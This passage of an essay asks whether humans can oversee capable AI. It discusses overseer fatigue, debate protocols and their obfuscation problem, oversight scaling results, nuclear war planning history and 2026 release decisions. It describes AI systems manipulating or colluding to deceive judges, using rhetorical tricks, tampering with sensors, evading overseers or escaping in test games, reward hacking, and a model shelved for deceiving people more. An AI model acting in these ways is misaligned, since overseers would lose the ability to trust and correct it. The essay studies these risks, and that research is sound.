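*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent is usually also its overseer. She is trying to get her own work done while judging steps that arrive faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. In research the paper cites, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. As she hands over more of the work, she gets less practice at it and becomes worse at judging it.

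Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to evaluate and retrain the agent, a possibility that did not arise in Bainbridge's plants. A tired overseer tends to approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training on her approvals could produce more such plans, which overseers would then scrutinise even less. This could happen without any developer intending it.

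The feedback loop is the most speculative part of the paper, which argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence for declining skills comes from people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays, not from people whose job was to oversee it. Overseeing AI may well have the same effect, but the claim needs more direct tests.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build friction into their agents. An agent could have the user record her own view before it shows her its recommendation, or ask her, when the stakes are high, what assumption her approval rests on. It could also reduce the number of decisions she has to make by presenting each completed logical unit of work for review as a whole and using automated checks for whatever needs no judgement.

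Other remedies are for deployers, the organisations that use the agents. They should schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Nobody should approve outputs they stand to benefit from, and managers should drop productivity targets that discourage careful reading. Deployers can also plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break or retraining.

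Bainbridge considered an idea similar to planted errors, which was to make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert. She thought this would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. That is probably less of a worry with AI agents, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment let through most of the dangerous commands. Her remark that people can write numbers in a log without noticing them is a bigger problem for Mitchell and colleagues, because people can presumably also type the same sentence every time an agent asks what their approval assumes.

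Some people think that better explanations and fuller records of what an agent did will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and that no interface alone will cure the fatigue of a long session. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. This could be a serious obstacle, because a company that adds friction to its product has to compete with companies that don't.

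The most promising remedies do not depend on the overseer's state of mind when a request arrives. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, separate roles, audits and planted errors remain effective even as her judgement declines. Slovic's thresholds likewise remain effective when she is alert but unmoved. In both cases, people with time to think decide in advance what should happen when the overseer is tired or numb.

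### What Anders might reply

Researchers who hold this view agree with Anders that unaided people fail predictably, and that neither expertise nor good intentions reliably prevent it, but they think these failures can be reduced. Anders also hoped to overcome them, but by changing the person, whereas these researchers mostly want to change her working conditions and the rules she follows.

Anders would probably have answered that paying closer attention to a prompt does not help an overseer imagine the consequences of a decision. Claude Eatherly paid attention to the weather over Hiroshima, and neither a rest break nor a second reviewer would have improved his report. Anders might have added that thresholds and impact statements turn a decision into work, because an official who fills in the form correctly can feel he has done his duty, whatever happens next.

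Slovic's own theory gives this reply some support. He holds that information without feeling lacks meaning and that people will not use it in their decisions. If so, someone has to feel something before anyone will write a procedure, or follow it once it becomes inconvenient. Slovic and colleagues propose using stories and pictures of individual victims to prompt deliberation, and statistics to match the response to the scale of the harm. This demands much less of the imagination than Anders did, because an official would have to picture only one victim well enough to care, and could rely on the statistics for the rest.

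## The view that overseers need not picture the consequences

Slovic's official still has to picture one victim, but some alignment researchers think an overseer can sensibly approve an action whose effects she cannot picture at all, as long as AI systems break the argument for it into steps small enough for her to check. If they are right, the Promethean gap could be as wide as Anders thought and do little harm, because overseers could make good decisions without closing it.

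### Checking and producing

Paul Christiano defended the idea behind this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong that people cannot verify a more capable system's plans, because verification is "much, much easier than generation" in almost every area of research and development. For example, someone who could never find the two prime factors of a huge number can confirm them with one multiplication, and someone who could not design a better engine can still test one.

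The engine example also shows where the reply is weakest. Engineers verify much of their work by trying things out, which works only if they can recover from a failure. Yudkowsky worried about plans that do their damage the first time anyone carries them out. Christiano agrees that people would have to get some decisions right on the first attempt, but he thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and smaller failures.

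Christiano also expects people to have help with the checking. Developers could keep training AI systems until they found one that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. Such a system would not need to care about people, because training would select it for how well it raises objections. Yudkowsky expects that systems this capable could also manipulate whoever judges their arguments. Christiano is unsure whether the ability to do research or the ability to manipulate will come first, but he thinks it may well be research, since developers will be training for it.

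Google DeepMind calls the general aim "amplified oversight". With help from AI, people should be able to judge a system's output about as well as if they understood its reasons for producing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes amplified oversight in the first of two lines of defence, which is to build a system that pursues what people intend. The second line, which includes monitoring and restrictions on access, should limit the harm if the first fails.

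### A debate before a human judge

The best-developed method of this kind is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way to train AI systems. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

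"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until one debater has nothing more to add, and never sees a full list of the merits of both places.

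Debate could help in the same way with the request to delete old hospital records. One AI system says the deletion is safe. Its rival objects that the pharmacy's software relies on those records. The first replies that the pharmacy switched to a separate copy last year, and the rival produces a line in a settings file that still points to the originals. The overseer only has to read that line and doesn't need to foresee the corrupted prescriptions herself, because the rival has already identified the danger.

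All this rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a short debate can settle a very long argument. Suppose an AI system claims that a plan is safe, and the claim is true only if ten supporting claims are all true. Each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels, which gives the argument a million endpoints. If the plan is unsafe, at least one of the top ten claims is false. The opponent names it, then names a false claim among the ten beneath it, and continues down the levels. After six such choices, the debate reaches a single endpoint that is simple enough for the judge to check, and she can ignore the other 999,999. If the plan is safe, every path ends in a true statement, so the opponent loses whichever path it takes.

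Irving and colleagues also proved how far this could go in principle. They replaced the judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can settle the questions in a class called P. If one AI system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, together they can settle the questions in NP, whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. A rival makes the test stricter. The first debater now wins only if there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge still finds in her favour:

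∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, optimal play settles any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

A weak judge can do this, for example, when two debaters dispute how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion. One debater states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which together determine the number in the upper half. If she is lying about the total, the count for at least one half must be false, and her opponent says which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after forty halvings they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that test, the judge only needs to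 add and subtract.

Irving and colleagues describe these results only as analogies. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computation to do so. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which a polynomial amount is enough. But the debaters must write out the whole argument, which gives up much of the advantage of following one path.

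### When nobody can find the flaw

The opponent in the million-endpoint argument always knew which of the ten claims was false. If only one endpoint is false and he doesn't know where it is, he has to guess at each level. His chance of guessing right is one in ten each time and one in a million overall. He will almost certainly lead the judge to a true statement and lose, even though he knows the argument is wrong somewhere.

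In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happens in practice. They ran debates on physics questions with people as both debaters and judge. Changing the rules fixed several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. But they found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

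To build such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He then defends that claim in the same way, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected so many false claims that he can support almost anything. An honest argument on a hard subject can be just as long and fragile. In both cases, one debater considers the argument sound, the other thinks it contains an error somewhere, and nearly every step the judge inspects is correct.

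For example, two debaters might argue about a number that is the product of two enormous primes. Both know from a quick test that the number has factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. To refute him, his opponent would have to say which interval contains a factor, and finding one is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty.

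Debate still works when an argument is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 1% of the million endpoints are false, a judge who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of catching a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't have arguments like that. Long experience can justify an expert's confidence in a conclusion even if the expert can't write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

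*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into supporting claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down too. A human judges the last round. The prover earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover has the direction right. If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover then can't do much better than guess where the estimates are wrong, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

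An honest prover can win only if her argument is stable, which means that small errors in the supporting claims cannot easily overturn the conclusion. If each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Critical flaws would have to turn up in a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. When an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, which is the safer mistake. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

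The million-endpoint argument does badly by this standard. Each claim in it needs all ten of its supporting claims, so ten small chances of error can add up, and ρ is 10. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of 1/ρ⁷ over six levels. That would be about one sixteen-thousandth if ρ were 4, but here it is one ten-millionth, and it would be hard to train a system on a signal that faint. The case for releasing a powerful AI model could easily be fragile in the same way, because the model is safe only if every one of its dangerous abilities is under control.

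### How oversight fares as the gap in ability widens

A structural limit, by definition, grows as systems become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models of different abilities play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one game the Guard judged a debate, and in another it looked for malicious code hidden in a program. The third was Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and the fourth simulated an AI system trying to escape from a company.

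Engels and colleagues rated general ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. When one player is 400 points ahead, the weaker player should win about one game in eleven. They calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise an even stronger one. Every step in such a chain has to work, so a chain of five steps that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 59% of the time. Across a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger.

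Debate did best because more capable models were better judges but hardly better at winning as debaters. That is encouraging if the judge can improve too, but a human judge's ability stays roughly the same, so she would depend on the chain of models between her and the strongest one. The debaters also argued against each other as instructed, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might collude to deceive the judge. All the players were AI models, most of them well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. Even so, a 51.7% success rate would be far too low for an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

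### How well people judge debates

Experiments with human judges usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, whether or not it is true. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a session with an adviser.

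Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most of them knew little about. One was "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of a capable AI model, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no real difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to the confident ones worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

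These results favour debate over a lone adviser, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. An overseer who judged releases with that accuracy would be of little use. The judges did not know the subject and read only a few hundred words, so a trained overseer with more time might do much better.

Debaters can also win with tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so an average trick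 might have less effect. But a system trained to win debates might discover much more effective ones.

Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Speaking order mattered even more, with judges right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Developers could correct for this by running each debate in both orders. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, which suggests that it helps judges to base verdicts on things they can inspect.

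A study of American courts offers similar evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers an AI assistant that checked cases against legal requirements and cited the documents behind each recommendation. For requirements that meant searching many documents, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The setting was about as favourable to checkable steps as it could be, because the reviewers were experts and the answers were somewhere in the file.

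In practice, people would judge few of the debates used in training. Irving and colleagues suggested leaving most of them to a model that predicts the human judge's verdicts, much as Amodei and colleagues had described for ratings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training with an AI judge produced less reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted, than ordinary training on AI feedback. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI judges weaker than the debaters mostly gained little from debate, and some did worse. Human verdicts that are right slightly more often than chance would also be poor training data for a model meant to predict them.

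### Proofs that people accept before they understand them

The best example of people safely accepting what they don't understand comes from mathematics. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers, written by an AI model, that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere must match the ordinary sphere smoothly. OpenAI published a proof of the central result in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program checks all the steps, so nobody has to follow the argument to know it is valid.

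Proof checking avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments because the checker examines every step, and would reject a proof with a single false step among a million. A debate examines only one path through an argument and relies on an opponent to choose it well.

Mathematicians are already adjusting their trust accordingly. One of the disproof's two routes uses tools that the topologist Kim Morrison helped to invent. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, observed that this route had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark is partly a joke, but Morrison also invited others to have their AI systems try to write a Lean proof.

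People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right thing. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, while the papers conclude that there are infinitely many. The first question in *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, is whether the formal statement matches the usual conjecture without hidden assumptions. To answer it, a person needs to understand the conjecture but not the proof.

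Understanding can also come later. After OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several colleagues and an AI model. Scott Aaronson, who hosted one of her talks, wrote that she probably came to understand it as well as anyone.

Such expert attention is scarce, and the theorists who run STOC, a leading theory of computing conference, have begun to ration it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. These authors may be unable to answer basic questions or say what to study next. STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous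 years.

For 2027, STOC's organisers allow each author at most five papers and publish all submissions under their authors' names. Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that reflects their own understanding of the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a reviewer may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Arendt worried that scientists would prove things nobody could express in ordinary speech, while the organisers have the narrower worry that authors cannot explain their own theorems to other specialists.

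The organisers call their rules experiments, and nobody yet knows whether they will work. They were responding to a loss of understanding and a flood of papers, and a proof checker would solve neither problem. Mathematicians can probably tolerate the loss of understanding, because a correct theorem does no harm before someone understands it. An AI system that people release before they understand it may do harm.

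### Why harm has no proof checker

A proof checker needs an exact statement to check, and nobody has written one for "this model will not cause serious harm". Engineers can state some narrower properties exactly, such as that a program never deletes a record on a protected list. A proof of that property would settle the hospital request if the pharmacy's records were on the list, but it could not show that the list is complete.

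Most of the relevant facts are about the world, and the most important ones are often about the future. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Likewise, nobody can observe the effects of releasing a model on the day of the decision. A debater can support a forecast with evidence the judge can check, such as test results or the history of a similar release, but the judge cannot check the outcome itself.

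Christiano accepts much of this. In a footnote to his reply, he lists difficulties that he considers at least as serious as Yudkowsky's. An AI system might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using methods so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering however long they examined the system's plan. Some harmful actions might have no recognisable consequences for many years, and by then the world might be too complex for people to judge. He also notes that many training methods seem limited to questions people could answer if they had far more computing power, and that limit may be too low.

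The claim that checking is easier than producing can be true of nearly all research and still be false of the approvals that matter most. A researcher who checks an engine or a proof has the finished object in front of her. An overseer approving a release has the model, but she wants to check what millions of people will do with it.

### How bad the outcome is

If the debaters do settle what will happen, the judge still has to decide how much it matters. Even the holiday debate works only if she can say which of two destinations she prefers once she knows the facts about both.

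Two AI systems might debate how quickly a city should replace its water treatment software. The fast schedule saves two million dollars more than the slow one but has a 1% chance of making 200,000 people ill, while the slow one has a 1% chance of making 2,000 people ill. Both systems state these facts truthfully, so neither has a lie to refute. If the judge is hardly more concerned about 200,000 people falling ill than about 2,000, she will choose the fast schedule, and training on her verdict will reward systems for proposing more plans like it.

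The debater who defends the slow schedule has a good reply. On average the fast schedule makes 2,000 people ill and the slow one 20, so the city would save only about a thousand dollars for each extra person it made ill. The judge can then ask herself whether she would make one person ill to save a thousand dollars, which nobody needs an enlarged imagination to answer. The debater has reduced the size of the harm to something a person can judge, as the six-step path did with the length of the argument.

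This is probably the best defense of the view against Anders, and it covers many decisions. But it assumes that 200,000 illnesses are exactly 200,000 times as bad as one. If that many patients would overwhelm the city's hospitals, the debaters could argue about that too, but they would have to do so separately.

Human extinction is much harder to divide. Dividing it by eight billion gives the judge one death in a surviving world and, as Anders would have pointed out, leaves out the loss of that world. She may not need a better picture of extinction to reject a plan that would probably cause it. But if a plan's promised benefit is enormous and its chance of causing extinction is one in a million, she has to decide whether that chance is small enough, and the debaters have no smaller case for her to compare it with.

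## The view that organisations decide which consequences are seen

A judge can weigh only the harms that somebody raises. In the hospital example, the pharmacy became the main issue in the debate because one debater happened to mention it. Inside a company or a government, somebody decides beforehand which effects the staff will estimate and who will read the results. Some historians and social scientists think these decisions matter more than any one person's imagination. On this view, overseers miss a consequence mainly because finding it is nobody's job, or because somebody would lose money or standing if it were found.

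Anders's own example is a good test, because American officials spent decades estimating what their nuclear weapons would do.

### Why planners counted blast and left out fire

A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with a blast wave and sets them on fire with heat. The separate fires can merge into a single mass fire, or firestorm. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden asked why American war planners calculated blast damage carefully and left out fire. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) describes Eden's scenario of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon. Fire would engulf everything within 3.5 to 6.4 miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck. Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that mass fire doubles the damage.

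Eden attributes the omission to what she calls an organisational frame. Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, quotes her definition: a frame determines "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", and which solutions are acceptable. The blast frame grew out of the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s Air Force analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage quite accurately. They knew that nuclear explosions start fires, but thought too many unknowns affected how the fires would spread.

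Nuclear tests then widened the difference. The testers wanted clean measurements of blast, so they took care to keep their test buildings from catching fire. Before a 1953 test that became famous for its photographs of a collapsing house, they made the house highly fire-resistant. Each test therefore improved the data on blast but added little to the data on fire, and fire damage continued to seem unpredictable.

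In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a government-funded method for predicting mass fires. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, deputy director of the staff that drew up the war plans, cancelled the research in the early 1990s. "To my mind, fire is gravy," he said, arguing that it only made everything worse and that nobody needed to measure it.

Hughes accepts Eden's account but is also persuaded by another explanation, much closer to Anders's, that the planners ignored fire because they found it too horrible to contemplate. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, replied that she had considered this and found that neither horror nor moral repugnance played a significant part, though she allowed that research on high-ranking officers might reveal more of both. Colley's remark supports her, because he talked about fire quite freely. Anders might have answered that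 further destruction had stopped registering with Colley.

Leaving out fire also suited people who wanted more weapons. The planners demanded a 95% assurance of destroying targets that directly threatened the United States. If one weapon has a 75% chance, two have a 94% chance, so the planners would need a third. Counting fire would raise the chance for each weapon and reduce the number required. Burr (2007) reports in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* that Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, thought the Strategic Air Command liked overkill because it brought prestige and a larger budget. In 1957 another insider, John Morse, reported that the Pentagon had suppressed a study and destroyed every copy. The study had found that planners could use smaller weapons if they counted all the effects of an explosion.

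In *Whole World on Fire*, a review of Eden's book, Zimmerman (2005) accuses her of mistaking inertia for conspiracy. He points out that nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires before the 1980s, and that the blast at Hiroshima destroyed a larger area than the fire. Brode (2005), in *Book review on fire*, also doubts there was a conspiracy, but calls Eden's findings "difficult to refute".

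Much of what Eden describes is inertia, so her explanation does not require a conspiracy. The lack of a method is a fair excuse for the 1950s, but it cannot explain why Colley stopped the work once Brode had a method. The Hiroshima explosion was small by later standards. Zimmerman himself writes that weapons above roughly 100 kilotons are useful mainly for starting fires, and many of the bombs in the American plans were at least ten times that size.

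### Who saw the deaths in SIOP-62

In 1960 President Eisenhower approved a joint staff to merge the nuclear plans of the Air Force, Navy and Army. The staff produced the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, SIOP-62, for the 1962 fiscal year. The plan would have sent over 1,700 weapons against 725 aiming points even if only the forces on alert had taken part.

Several senior officials objected that the planners had considered only blast. One was George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser. Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing in November 1960 had "frightened the devil out of" him, but he had only weeks left in office and did not change the plan. The planning staff dismissed the objection the following June, writing that firestorms "may or may not occur".

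The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, did estimate deaths in a June 1961 report, which Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) describes. They estimated that an attack by the full force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, 104 million people in China and 2.6 million in Poland. The Chiefs sent these figures to the secretary of defense so that the national security adviser could answer questions from a former secretary of state.

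Most of the people working on the plans knew much less. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a Pentagon consultant. Colonels on the Air Force staff told him they had never seen a total for the dead. They had exact figures for targets and aircraft but "not victims", he recalled in Democracy Now!'s *The Doomsday Machine*. He suspected no total existed, and drafted a question to the Joint Chiefs in President Kennedy's name, expecting it to embarrass them.

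In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) recounts that the Joint Chiefs answered promptly and without embarrassment when asked how many people their nuclear war plans would kill. A graph on a single sheet, marked for the president's eyes only, projected 275 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China within hours and 325 million within six months. A second answer, covering the rest of the world, brought the total to roughly 600 million. Ellsberg adds that the Chiefs had counted only deaths from blast and fallout. Burr (2023) notes that nobody has yet found the document, so the figure of 600 million rests on Ellsberg's account.

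The colonels' ignorance is good evidence for the organisational view. Their work did not require them to know the number and secrecy kept it from them, but no limit of human imagination would have prevented them from reading it. Eden describes a later briefing at which someone broke the unspoken rules by asking, "How many people do you kill?" The officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

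The Joint Chiefs are better evidence for Anders, because they knew the total and reported it calmly. But Ellsberg looked at the same graph and thought that "this piece of paper should not exist", so an enormous number can still move some people. Burr reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, was appalled too. McNamara pushed for a plan that could spare cities at first, but its planners still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. If a frightened president and an appalled defense secretary could change so little, Anders's remedy of stretching the imagination looks inadequate by itself, even if his diagnosis is right.

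Burr writes that casualty estimates eventually helped persuade President Nixon to seek alternatives to all-out attack, which led to a directive in 1974. But the attack options planners offered into the 1980s still required large numbers of weapons.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs carefully examined an outcome even harder to imagine. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The energy released by fusion could then heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to his superior Arthur Compton, and several physicists worked on the calculations.

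Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses, chiefly as radiation. Three scientists from the project set out the calculation in a 1946 report. Where they did not know how readily nitrogen reacts, they deliberately assumed a high value, which made the reaction seem more likely to spread. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce. The scientists still thought further work highly desirable, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

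Compton later gave the writer Pearl Buck a more alarming version. He told her, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that it had turned out to be slightly less. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, insisted that there was never any such probability because ignition was impossible. It is also hard to understand how a meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

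If Compton did apply that limit, he was accepting up to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting the loss of every later generation. Hardly any of those people knew about the decision.

The physicists could picture the end of life on earth no better than the Joint Chiefs could picture 600 million deaths, but they investigated it anyway, probably because it was a physics problem they knew how to solve and because they would have died too. A reassuring answer would also have let the project continue, whereas taking fire seriously would have disrupted a planning method the Air Force had used for years. The case suggests that an organisation can examine an unimaginable outcome when the question suits its expertise and interests.

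This is a rather easy case, though. Bethe said he disbelieved in the danger "from the first minute", and people investigate a danger more willingly when they expect to rule it out. Teller also raised the question without any routine requiring it. Organisations may decide which consequences to investigate properly, but they depend on somebody to think of them first.

### What a human overseer can legitimise

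Laws often respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee those decisions. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. People often fail to spot an algorithm's mistakes, and sometimes override it when it is right.

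His second argument, which is more important here, is that requiring oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable and so help a government to adopt it. Suppose a welfare agency buys software that often wrongly accuses people of fraud. The agency can defend the purchase by saying that a caseworker reviews every accusation. If she has five minutes for each and seldom disagrees with the software, the review protects hardly any of the people wrongly accused. It does protect the agency and the vendor, because she will take the blame for mistakes she had little chance of catching.

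Green proposed "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead. This moves the hard question from the caseworker to the people who chose the software. It also demands a lot of the reviewers, who could easily become another group that approves whatever reaches them.

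The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

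Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system. Awareness is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Article 14 sets no measure of success, such as the share of planted errors that overseers must catch. Green's standard would require evidence of that kind before anyone used the system.

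These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not cover a developer's decision to release a general-purpose model, the case where the comparison with the bomb is closest.

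### Recent decisions at AI companies

Release decisions still depend mainly on the companies' own procedures, which can work. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

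Nobody at OpenAI needed to picture what GPT-6.1 Astra might do to millions of users, because the company had tests for deception, a standard and someone with the authority to say no. But OpenAI set the standard itself and could lower it. Saying no may also have been relatively easy, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A developer that expected to lose a year to its competitors would find it much harder to say no.

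An outsider can correct a company's account of itself, as happened at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In a separate assessment based on internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

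Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to reach these conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on a summary, as it once did because of the secrecy around SIOP-62. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's work prompted the announcement.

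Outside checks of this sort may soon be more common. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had voluntarily agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before anyone knows exactly what the standards contain.

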